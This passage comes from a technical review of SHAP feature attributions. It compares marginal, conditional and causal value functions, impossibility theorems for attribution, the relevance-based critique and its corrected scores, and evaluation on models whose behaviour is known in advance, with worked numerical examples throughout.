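Conditional SHAP values can be odd even when the prediction is ordinary. If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the model returns 0, its average output, and marginal SHAP gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ +0.4 and $x_1$ −0.4, because someone who learned only $x_2$ would expect an output of 0.8, and learning $x_1$ would then correct that expectation. These values sensibly describe how someone's expectations change, but it would be wrong to read them as two opposing effects inside the model.

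Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect with real data. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting method kept only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, whose coefficients were zero.

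### Inputs that could not occur

Marginal SHAP has the opposite fault. In the small model, cases with $x_1=1$ have values of $x_2$ that average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Marginal SHAP draws $x_2$ from the whole population, so it will sometimes pair $x_1=1$ with $x_2=-2$, which is more than four and a half standard deviations below that average. This is harmless if the model ignores $x_2$, but a model that uses both features may have had nothing like this combination in its training data, and its test score doesn't show how it behaves there.

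*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) studies combinations of input values that are strictly impossible. The paper notes that companies usually keep data in several linked tables and merge them into one before training a model, and that the merged table no longer records the rules the data obeyed. In its loan example, each age belongs to exactly one life stage (young, middle or older). KernelSHAP doesn't use that rule, so it runs the model on a 35-year-old in the "older" stage.

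To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues built a predictor with two features, age and life stage. It returns 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else, and adds an extra term only when age and life stage contradict each other. No real row contains such a contradiction, so the output for every possible applicant depends on age alone. In 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions, the filled-in data contained a contradiction and activated the extra term. As they made that term larger, KernelSHAP ranked life stage above age more often, although age still came first in most cases.

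Two existing remedies still broke the rule on the same predictor. Conditional SHAP with an estimated distribution did so in 4.8% of coalitions, and ManifoldShap, which discards inputs that a separate classifier labels as unlike the data, did so in 5.1%. RelShap looks up the rules in the database or finds them in the data, and allows only completions that obey them. It therefore had no violations, and it gave age the larger attribution regardless of the size of the extra term.

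For a 35-year-old applicant whom a model had refused a loan, KernelSHAP ranked life stage first, with an attribution of +0.23, while RelShap gave life stage zero and ranked age first. Lee and colleagues computed both explanations exactly, over all coalitions and background cases, so the difference did not come from random variation in a background sample.

The experiment shows convincingly that marginal SHAP can report behaviour that no applicant would encounter. Whether RelShap's answer is more accurate depends on what one wants to know. The predictor's formula contains life stage, so entering a contradictory application would change the output. Lee and colleagues treat that behaviour as irrelevant when they decide that age is the right answer.

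Their remedy can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. In an appendix, they let $x_1$ take the values 1 to 8 with equal probability and set $x_2$ to half of $x_1$, rounded up. If the model returns $x_2$, then at $x_1=8$, $x_2=4$ their formulas give marginal attributions of 0 to $x_1$ and 1.5 to $x_2$. When the method takes into account that $x_1$ determines $x_2$, each feature gets 0.75.

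On real datasets the rankings changed a good deal. With the basic version of RelShap, the average distance between the old and new top-three lists was 0.45, on a scale where 0.5 means the lists share two of their three features. These datasets have no known right answer, so the distance cannot show whether the explanations improved. RelShap also depends on the rules being true. In a small dataset every 35-year-old might happen to rent, and the software could treat that coincidence as a rule. Users are supposed to check the rules before applying them.

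*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that the impossible inputs can distort the explanation of a detector that works perfectly. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every point in that 1%. The obvious explanation is that the first five features don't match the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest attributions.

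A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate throughout. Marginal SHAP makes these errors because it fills in absent features by combining parts of different points, some with a hidden value of 0 and some with 1. This creates mismatched points, which the detector correctly flags as outliers.

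This is better evidence against marginal SHAP than the RelShap predictor is, because nobody deliberately built strange behaviour into the detector. It is also a favourable case for conditional SHAP, because outlier detection depends on relationships between features. Frye and colleagues also wrote the data-generating process, so they could sample from the true conditional distributions.

### Causal Shapley values

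The causal version accounts for how changing one feature affects other features. Frye and colleagues mention disease severity, treatment and mortality as a case where features are entangled, and a similar model shows how much the versions can differ. Suppose a risk score is $f=2s-0.5t$, where $s$ is the severity of a patient's illness and $t$ is the intensity of treatment. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8 because doctors treat sicker patients more intensively. A patient with $s=1$ and $t=1$ has a score of 1.5.

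| Version | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Causal, if severity affects treatment | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Causal, if treatment affects severity | 1.2 | +0.3 |

The sign of the treatment's attribution depends on the version of SHAP. Conditional SHAP makes it positive because intensive treatment is a sign that the patient is very ill. Given only that $t=1$, the expected severity is 0.8 and the expected score is 1.1, above the average of 0. Marginal SHAP uses only the coefficient of −0.5 and gives a negative value.

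In the third row, severity affects treatment. Setting treatment to 1 leaves severity at its average, so the value of treatment alone is −0.5. Setting severity to 1 raises the expected treatment to 0.8, so the value of severity alone is 2 minus 0.4, or 1.6. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.8 for severity and −0.3 for treatment. In the fourth row the effect runs the other way, as it might if the treatment made patients sicker, and the sign of treatment's value changes again. The data and the model are the same in both rows. An analyst has to know which way the effect runs, and can't learn that from a correlation of 0.8.

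Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional expectation but, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains, allow only coalitions that fit the causal structure. If severity must come before treatment, only one order remains in this example, and the attributions are 1.6 and −0.1. These values no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom, because the order of the features now matters.

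A causal Shapley value describes the model's output, even when the causal diagram is correct. It may not match what would happen to the patient, because the model's coefficient for treatment might be wrong. *cc-Shapley* (2026) distinguishes causal Shapley values from do-Shapley values, which use the actual outcome instead of the model's prediction. Only do-Shapley values are meant to support claims about the world, and they depend on causal assumptions that cannot be derived from the prediction model.

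A causal value of zero is also ambiguous. A feature always gets zero if intervening on it never changes the value of any coalition. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a feature can also get zero when it raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others, so that its contributions cancel.

Few analysts have a causal diagram they trust for all their features, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the marginal and conditional versions as more practical. It also recommends them over a fixed baseline, because choosing that baseline is itself a problem.

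### The dispute over dependence

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP by distinguishing a real person's features from the numbers entered into a program. Although age and life stage go together in real people, one can change the entry for age and leave the other entries alone, and the entries are the only causes of the program's output. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the average output with the others distributed as before, which is the marginal value. This argument requires no assumptions about how age, income or illness affect one another.

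On this view, Lundberg and Lee computed the right quantity but described it as an approximation to the conditional expectation, which is the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) accept the conditional expectation as the definition of a coalition's value, partly because it is the best guess of the prediction under squared error when only some of the features are known. By this definition, KernelSHAP may be badly wrong when features are strongly dependent, and they add that fully independent features are very rare in real data. They propose several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, such as assuming that the features are jointly normal or giving more weight to training cases that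 resemble the one being explained.

Experiments have favored both the conditional and the marginal versions, but each experiment measured error against the values its own version defines. Aas and colleagues measured error against the true conditional values. In simulations with ten skewed features, their best method reduced the average error of the attributions to 0.199, from 1.182 with KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP, in the version of the time, had almost the same error as KernelSHAP, at 1.181. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and found smaller errors with marginal SHAP, but they measured error against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal value. Neither experiment can show which target is right. The work of Aas and colleagues is still useful to anyone who has already chosen the conditional version, because it shows how much the estimation method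 matters.

They also applied both versions to an XGBoost model of mortgage default with 28 features taken from customers' bank transactions, and added up the attributions within twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their version was the group that lowered it most under KernelSHAP. They trust their version because of the simulations, but nobody knows the true values for this customer, even by their definition.

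Grouping features helps in simple cases. In the model $f=x_1$, the attributions of the two features add up to 1 under either version, so the disagreement disappears if a chart shows them as one group. The mortgage example shows that grouping does not always work, because features in different groups can still be correlated and the model can respond to combinations of them.

Frye and colleagues make a different argument for accounting for dependence between features. If two features are always equal, the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ give the same output for every real case. When both features equal 1, marginal SHAP gives attributions of 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second, while conditional SHAP gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Frye and colleagues think models that behave identically on the data should have identical explanations. They add that marginal SHAP is a poor way to study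 a model's formula anyway, because a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

Frye and colleagues also show that conditional values provide information about the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no features about their use of other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's global conditional values, which they had weighted by the recorded outcomes. They prove that the two must agree as a model approaches the true probabilities. This agreement is not guaranteed for a poor model, and the result does not apply to a chart of mean absolute values.

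Sundararajan and Najmi accept neither side's version as the natural one. They argue that the uniqueness theorem does little to justify any one method when so many value functions are available, and that the axioms should apply to the model itself. They prefer the fixed baseline and prove that it is unique under axioms of that kind. With this method, a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero. The analyst still has to choose the baseline, and that choice alone can move a feature from first place to zero, as in the model with features $a$ and $b$.

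They also found a practical problem with conditional SHAP. Suppose software estimates the conditional expectation by averaging over training cases that match the known features exactly. If each of a patient's ten values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. The first feature in every order then gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, and all ten features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Averaging over similar patients avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that level of similarity.

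### Choosing by purpose

In 2020, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee suggested resolving the dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP by asking whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) turns this distinction into a rule, with marginal SHAP for explaining the model and conditional SHAP for exploring relationships in the data.

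The rule works well for some purposes. Suppose an engineer has two sensors with nearly identical readings and wants to know which one a model depends on, in case one fails. Marginal SHAP is the better choice because it tests the model on the kind of mismatched inputs that a failed sensor would create. A researcher who wants to know which survey questions carry information about an outcome can use conditional SHAP with a good model, or retrain the model on different sets of questions.

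These examples also suggest a distinction that the rule leaves out, between unlikely combinations of inputs and impossible ones. Two sensors that normally agree could disagree tomorrow, but a person's age and life stage cannot conflict if life stage is defined by age. It makes sense to ask how a model handles an unusual combination that might occur, but much less sense to average over combinations that are impossible by definition. RelShap removes the impossible combinations and, by default, keeps the unlikely ones. An engineer who wants an explanation that is true to the model therefore still has to decide which inputs the explanation should cover.

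The rule gives no clear answer for an audit of discrimination. Suppose a lender's model never reads an applicant's sex, but other features reveal it. Conditional SHAP may give sex a substantial attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a false alarm, because an auditor could conclude that the model is sensitive to sex when it is not. Frye and colleagues consider the zero from marginal SHAP the error, because it hides that the predictions carry information about sex. Both are right about what the numbers mean. "Does the model use sex?" can mean either that the model reads the entry for sex or that its output varies with sex, and an auditor probably wants to know both.

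A refused applicant may instead want to know what to change. A higher income might also lead to fewer late payments, an effect that marginal SHAP leaves out. Conditional SHAP includes the correlation between income and late payments whether or not income affects them. The causal version represents the right kind of change, but it needs a causal diagram and averages the effect over coalitions in which the applicant's other features are unknown. Since the lender knows those features, it could run the model on the applicant's own record with a higher income and whatever other changes would realistically follow.

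Stating the purpose rules out some bad choices of value function but often leaves more than one that is defensible, and a party with an interest in the result can distort it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* endorses Sundararajan and Najmi's proposal that every paper name the value function it used, so that readers at least know what the numbers measure.

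## Mathematical proofs about what attributions can and cannot establish

Naming the value function tells readers what an attribution measures, but they usually want it to answer some further question. An applicant whose income has a positive attribution may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score even more. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give an example in which the attribution misleads. Their model has a single feature:

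$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

In the background data, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, and $x$, the only feature, receives the whole difference from the average, +2. The model's output is highest at $x=1$, so any change to $x$ lowers it, even though the positive attribution and above-average $x$ suggest that a larger $x$ would raise it.

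Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many kinds of model, no rule for interpreting attributions is reliable, even if it uses their size as well as their sign.

### Inferring how a model behaves near a case

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is one function of income plus another function of age, the attribution for income depends only on the first function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's rates of change along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

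The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which models that differ near the case can be adjusted elsewhere to give the same average. Linear models are not rich enough, because dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient. Neural networks easily meet the condition. Some of the background data must also lie outside the range of inputs that the analyst is asking about.

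Bilodeau and colleagues treat the interpretation of an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, an analyst has to decide from the attributions alone, without running the model, whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. Both are worst-case probabilities across the models in the class.

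Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. Guessing at any other rate gives the same total, so a useful test has to exceed it. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear attributions exceeds 100%.

To see why, suppose the background consists of three applicants, who earn €20,000, €40,000 and €60,000, and the score depends only on income. Under model A, the score rises by 1 point per thousand euros up to an income of €45,000 and then falls at the same rate. Model B has the same shape but peaks at €35,000. Model C is flat between €35,000 and €45,000 and falls by 1 point per thousand euros on either side.

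| Model | Score at €20,000 | Score at €40,000 | Score at €60,000 | Average | Attribution at €40,000 | Score at €45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | +10 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | +10 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 60 | 45 | 50 | +10 | 60 |

For the applicant who earns €40,000, income has an attribution of +10 under all three models. Another €5,000 would raise the score under A, lower it under B and leave it unchanged under C. A rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether the score would increase cannot distinguish between the models. If the rule predicts an increase with probability $q$, its sensitivity is at most $q$ because of model A, and its specificity is at most $1-q$ because of model B, so the two add up to at most 100%.

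The general proof uses the same idea. One can choose any behaviour near the case and then adjust the model elsewhere until the average, and therefore the attribution, has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to several features, so if all three models also added the same function of age, the attribution for income would still be +10.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know which change would improve the outcome, as in the example. In spurious-feature detection, a developer wants to know whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as the type of scanner that produced a medical image. Models A and C show the difficulty with the second task, since their attributions are equal even though A responds to small changes in income and C doesn't. Under the assumptions of one of the paper's propositions, the attribution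 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

The attribution of +10 is correct for all three models, since in each one the applicant's income puts the score 10 points above the average for this background. The theorem limits what the attribution can establish about whether the score would rise or fall if income changed slightly. It doesn't affect claims about accuracy, because neither the attributions nor the proof uses recorded outcomes.

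### How much the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the worst case, and extra knowledge about a model can make attributions more useful. Suppose a lender builds its model so that the score either never falls or never rises as income increases, and an applicant earns more than everyone in the background data. A positive marginal SHAP value then shows that the score tends to rise with income. Developers sometimes impose such constraints, but readers can't tell from a SHAP chart whether they have.

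Attributions for several neighbouring cases can also contain more information than attributions for a single case. In the example, the three models' attributions at an income of €45,000 would be +15, +5 and +10, which distinguishes the models. But the analyst has to run the model at €45,000 to get these attributions, and can then answer the question from the score alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for marginal SHAP and leave the conditional version to future work. Conditional SHAP is not linear in the sense used here, because when features are correlated, it can give age part of the credit for a function of income. The problem still occurs with a single feature, where the two versions agree, so conditional SHAP also gives +10 for models A, B and C.

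Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem arises in trained models, using five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, examined 20 cases, and checked how well the attributions predicted the networks' behaviour in the two tasks. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the rate of correct detections at each rate of false alarms. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it.

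The failure therefore also occurs in models that weren't designed to produce it. But the paper reports the results only as plots, without summary statistics, so it is hard to judge how large the shortfall was or how much it varied between datasets. The results for the networks are also little evidence about the boosted trees that clinical researchers usually explain with SHAP.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the task first and then query the model directly. For recourse, the analyst decides which feature may change, by how much, and what counts as an improvement, then runs the model on many inputs within that range and counts how often the output improves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this test becomes reliable with enough evaluations, which they put at about 20,000 in the setting they work out.

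The number of random inputs needed depends on how small an exception the analyst wants to find. If the score drops in 1% of the range, 300 random inputs will all miss that part only about 5% of the time. Finding an exception a hundred times smaller with the same reliability takes about 30,000 inputs. Exact marginal SHAP takes more model evaluations than that. With ten features and 100 background cases, it takes about 100,000, because it evaluates each of the 1,024 coalitions on every background case.

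Direct queries require the analyst to know what to ask. A SHAP chart covers every feature at once, so it may draw attention to one that nobody thought to examine. That is a reason to use the chart to choose questions, which the analyst can then answer by running the model.

### A relevant feature with a SHAP value of zero

Xuanxiang Huang, Olivier Létoffé and Joao Marques-Silva make a more radical criticism. They argue that exact SHAP values, calculated without any sampling error, can rank a model's features in the wrong order. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a small regression tree, a model that reaches a number through a series of yes/no questions. It has two features, each 0 or 1:

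| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. The background gives all four rows equal weight, which makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The average output is 3/4. If only feature 1 is known, the expected output is 1, the mean of the last two rows. If only feature 2 is known, it is 5/4, the mean of 3/2 and 1. If both are known, it is 1.

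Feature 1 therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4. SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2, even though feature 1 is the only feature that matters for keeping the output at 1.

This criticism depends on a logical definition of which features matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, where removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values vary while the rest stay fixed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, in which case it also belongs to at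 least one contrastive explanation. In the tree, the only abductive explanation is feature 1 by itself, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

Another of their examples, with three features, has the same problem as the tree. The only relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0, and the irrelevant ones have values of about 0.08 and −0.5. They also constructed models with continuous inputs and outputs, which show that the problem doesn't come from using so few possible values. In one of these, the output near the case being explained equals feature 1, but SHAP gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 0.5. That model's output has a sudden jump, but another model without jumps has the same SHAP values.

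### Sufficiency and average shifts

One can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that SHAP got the tree wrong. Feature 1 gets a zero because two real shifts, +1/4 and −1/4, cancel. SHAP measures how far learning a feature moves the expected output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be learned. Relevance depends on whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. These are different properties, so SHAP and relevance can rank the same features differently.

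Huang and Marques-Silva considered this reply themselves. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the possibility that attribution and relevance are unrelated measures. It responds that proponents of Shapley values promised more, and quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that features with no influence on a prediction get a contribution of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that Shapley values are widely accepted as a measure of a feature's actual influence.

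This is a fair complaint about how people describe SHAP, but it doesn't show that the method breaks its own rule. Under the rule, a feature with no influence gets a value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero can still have influence, as in the case of an applicant with exactly the average income. The axiom also uses "no influence" more narrowly, to mean that a feature adds nothing to any coalition. Feature 2 does add something, because a person who knows neither feature expects an output of 3/4 and should expect 5/4 after learning that feature 2 is 1.

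The exact zero also depends on the background. Suppose feature 2 is 1 in 90% of the background cases instead of half, while feature 1 is still 1 in half of them. The same calculation gives −0.20 for feature 1 and +0.05 for feature 2, so feature 1 ranks first by absolute value. But an irrelevant feature still has a nonzero value, and this part of the criticism holds for most backgrounds. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) had listed nonzero values for irrelevant features as one of four kinds of mismatch between SHAP and relevance. Another was zero values for relevant features.

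The tree most undermines claims about how a model reasons. For this case, a program can compute the function by checking feature 1, finding that it is 1, and returning 1 without reading feature 2. SHAP gives feature 1 a value of zero and feature 2 a value of 0.25, so anyone who took the values as a record of the program's steps would wrongly conclude that it read feature 2 and not feature 1. It is still correct to say that feature 2 shifted the expected output by 0.25 on average, relative to the stated background.

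### Shapley values for sufficiency

The critics' own diagnosis changed over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count. By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues no longer objected to Shapley values as such and put the whole blame on the value function. They kept the Shapley formula and replaced the expected output with a test of sufficiency:

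$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the tree, $v_a$ is 1 for feature 1 alone and for both features together, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. These scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms because they are Shapley values of a different game. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for predictions with no numerical order, such as a choice between three diseases.

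The corrected scores work well for the question about sufficiency but discard information that ordinary SHAP keeps. They are never negative, so they cannot show which features raised the output and which lowered it. They can also hide large differences in the size of features' effects. In the model $f=100x_1+x_2$, only fixing both features guarantees the exact output, so each gets 0.5, although a change in $x_1$ has a hundred times the effect of an equal change in $x_2$.

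For models that predict a number, the analyst can instead set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, and this choice can change the corrected scores. With a tolerance of 0.5 in the tree, 3/2 counts as the same output as 1, so either feature alone guarantees the prediction and both corrected scores become 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues state this tolerance for the tree in their 2024 paper, but they list explanations as if 3/2 were a different output from 1. The 2026 paper avoids the inconsistency by requiring exact equality.

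A guarantee must also hold for every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that no real person could have. Checking this is too slow for complex models, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, looks for exceptions only in a sample. When the sample is the training data, this brings back a problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found in conditional SHAP. If only one person in the data has a certain exact income, no other row can be an exception, so that income will seem to guarantee the prediction however the model uses it.

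In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues ran SHAP on all 112 possible cases of six small decision trees and found 43 mismatches, in which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. They found none with a simpler variant whose value function is the probability that the prediction stays the same. The trees came from their group's earlier work on counterexamples, so the count cannot show how common such mismatches are elsewhere.

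In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under SHAP and nuSHAP for models trained on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives the highest ranks the most weight. The average overlap was 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, but that conclusion is too strong for the iris data.

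They also argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that used SHAP. The experiment alone doesn't justify this, because a disagreement between two definitions cannot show that one of them is wrong. The case for reassessment is stronger where a publication treated a high SHAP value as proof that the prediction depended on that feature, or a low value as proof that it did not.

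### Additivity and duplicate features

Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, without which Shapley's formula would not be unique. They quote game theorists who consider the axiom convenient but "not nearly so innocent" as the others. For additive models, the formula gives sensible results, such as a coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Kumar and colleagues argue that the results are much less informative when a model multiplies features together.

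Shapley values can correctly divide a joint effect between features without showing which feature the output is most sensitive to. For example, a model might return the product of two independent features, each with mean 0. When $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, the output is 1. If either feature is absent, the expected output is 0, so only the full coalition has any value and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. But adding 1 to $x_1$ would raise the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to $x_2$ would raise it to 11.

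Duplicating a feature in the dataset can also change the attributions. Suppose a model returns 1 if features A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature equals 1 in half of the background data, independently of the other. For a case where both are 1, each gets an attribution of 0.375. Now suppose the dataset also contains a copy of B, called C, which doesn't change the model's output for any real case. Kumar and colleagues show that conditional SHAP treats the copy as another player. A's attribution rises to about 0.417, while B and C get about 0.167 each. A now ranks above B, and even the sum for B and C is lower than the 0.375 that B had alone.

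They point out that this matters for discrimination audits, where B might be a protected characteristic and C a feature that matches it perfectly. Two auditors who list the features differently could report different figures for the same model. Marginal SHAP avoids the change if the model never uses C.

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections concern what people want from an explanation rather than what can be proved. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction, which may not be an alternative anyone had in mind. For example, if a model returns only 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse", its average prediction might be 0.7, which no applicant can receive.

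They also borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow unusually long if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. People tend to prefer temperature as the explanation, because every long-winged beetle needs the right temperature but neither mutation is necessary by itself. If the baseline has none of the three conditions, a long-winged beetle with one mutation gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for temperature and 1/2 for the mutation. This even split is reasonable for that beetle, because removing either condition would prevent the long wings, but it doesn't reflect the pattern across beetles that makes temperature the more useful explanation.

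Kumar and colleagues list several questions that developers may want an explanation to answer, such as whether a feature contains a processing error, whether the model is biased, and whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. They accept that Shapley values could help start an investigation into any of these questions, but doubt that the values answer any of them directly. A developer can test the last one by retraining the model without the feature and comparing the errors.

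### Whether imperfect methods are still worth using

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar argues against what he calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on an explanation method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. He agrees with many of the criticisms of these methods as guidance for research, but people need to interpret models now, and he thinks they should use imperfect methods that do more good than harm.

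The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would abandon SHAP over a single counterexample, but a weaker one to Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem covers a whole class of methods and whose experiments found poor results with ordinary trained networks. Harm from a toaster is also obvious when it happens, whereas an applicant who follows a misleading attribution may never find out that it was misleading. Molnar concedes that measuring whether explanation methods are beneficial overall would hardly be feasible, because this requires a representative sample of their uses and a way to measure success.

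His best evidence is mathematical. If a model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate curve for each feature, a plot of marginal SHAP values against a feature's values reproduces that feature's curve, shifted up or down by a constant. Models A, B and C are additive, so their plots would show peaks or plateaus in three different places. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies to the attributions for one case, whereas each plot contains the attributions for many incomes. A researcher who knows that a model is additive can therefore learn a great deal from a dependence plot.

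Molnar acknowledges that interpretation is harder when features interact. The regression tree and the product model both have interactions, as do most of the boosted trees and neural networks that researchers explain with SHAP. He also reports that different explanation methods have usually given him a coherent picture of a model. This is some reassurance, but partial dependence plots and marginal SHAP both average the model's output over background data, so they can agree because they share a weakness.

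He mainly compares an imperfect interpretation with no interpretation. An analyst who can compute SHAP values can usually also run the model on changed inputs, so for a specific question it is fairer to compare SHAP with a direct test.

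## Tests on models whose behaviour is known in advance

Running a model on changed inputs shows how the model responds to them. This can be used to grade an explanation only if someone already knows what the explanation should have shown, and for most trained models nobody does. If a SHAP chart for an X-ray model highlights a corner of the image, the explainer may be wrong, or the model may really respond to something in that corner. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that a sensible-looking chart is just as ambiguous, because a faulty explainer can make a faulty model look reasonable. They found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but having more measures does not tell anyone what a correct explanation would show.

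Experimenters therefore set up cases in which they know the answer beforehand. They have three main ways of doing so.

| Design | What the experimenter knows | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | The rule that generated the outcomes | The model and the explainer together recovered that rule | Whether they would recover the rule behind real data |
| Planted shortcut | One signal that the trained model uses | The explainer can reveal a signal of that kind | Whether it would reveal a signal that nobody suspects |
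| Transparent model | The model's whole formula | The explainer is accurate for that formula | Whether it is accurate for large trained models |

The regression tree of Létoffé and colleagues and the age predictor of Lee and colleagues are transparent models. If a model's formula is linear, the marginal SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients, so the test checks only the software. If the formula has interactions, the experimenter has to decide what the right answer is, because the formula doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect among the features. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which explainers missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. He also notes that few datasets come with annotated correct explanations.

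Simulated data raises a different problem because the model may learn a rule other than the one the experimenter wrote. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome equals $x_1$. The model $f=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ has a mean squared error of only 0.025, against 1 for always predicting the mean. Marginal SHAP gives the two features equal global importance, which correctly describes the model even though the outcome depends only on $x_1$. An experimenter who compares these importances with the simulation's rule will wrongly attribute the mismatch to SHAP, when it arose in training.

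### True effects in simulated business data

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024), a large simulation study, examines the step from explaining a model to drawing conclusions about the outcome. The researchers also reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a similar method that fits a simple linear model around one case. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about relationships in the data. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

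To find out how risky this is, they generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, using three levels each for the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. For every dataset, they trained several kinds of model on 80% of the cases, kept the best one, and compared its explanations with the true rule in two ways.

Their measure of direction is based on a feature's true marginal effect, the change in the outcome when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. They moved one feature up or down by set amounts and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. This test uses attributions for several neighbouring inputs, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about a single attribution doesn't rule out SHAP doing well on it.

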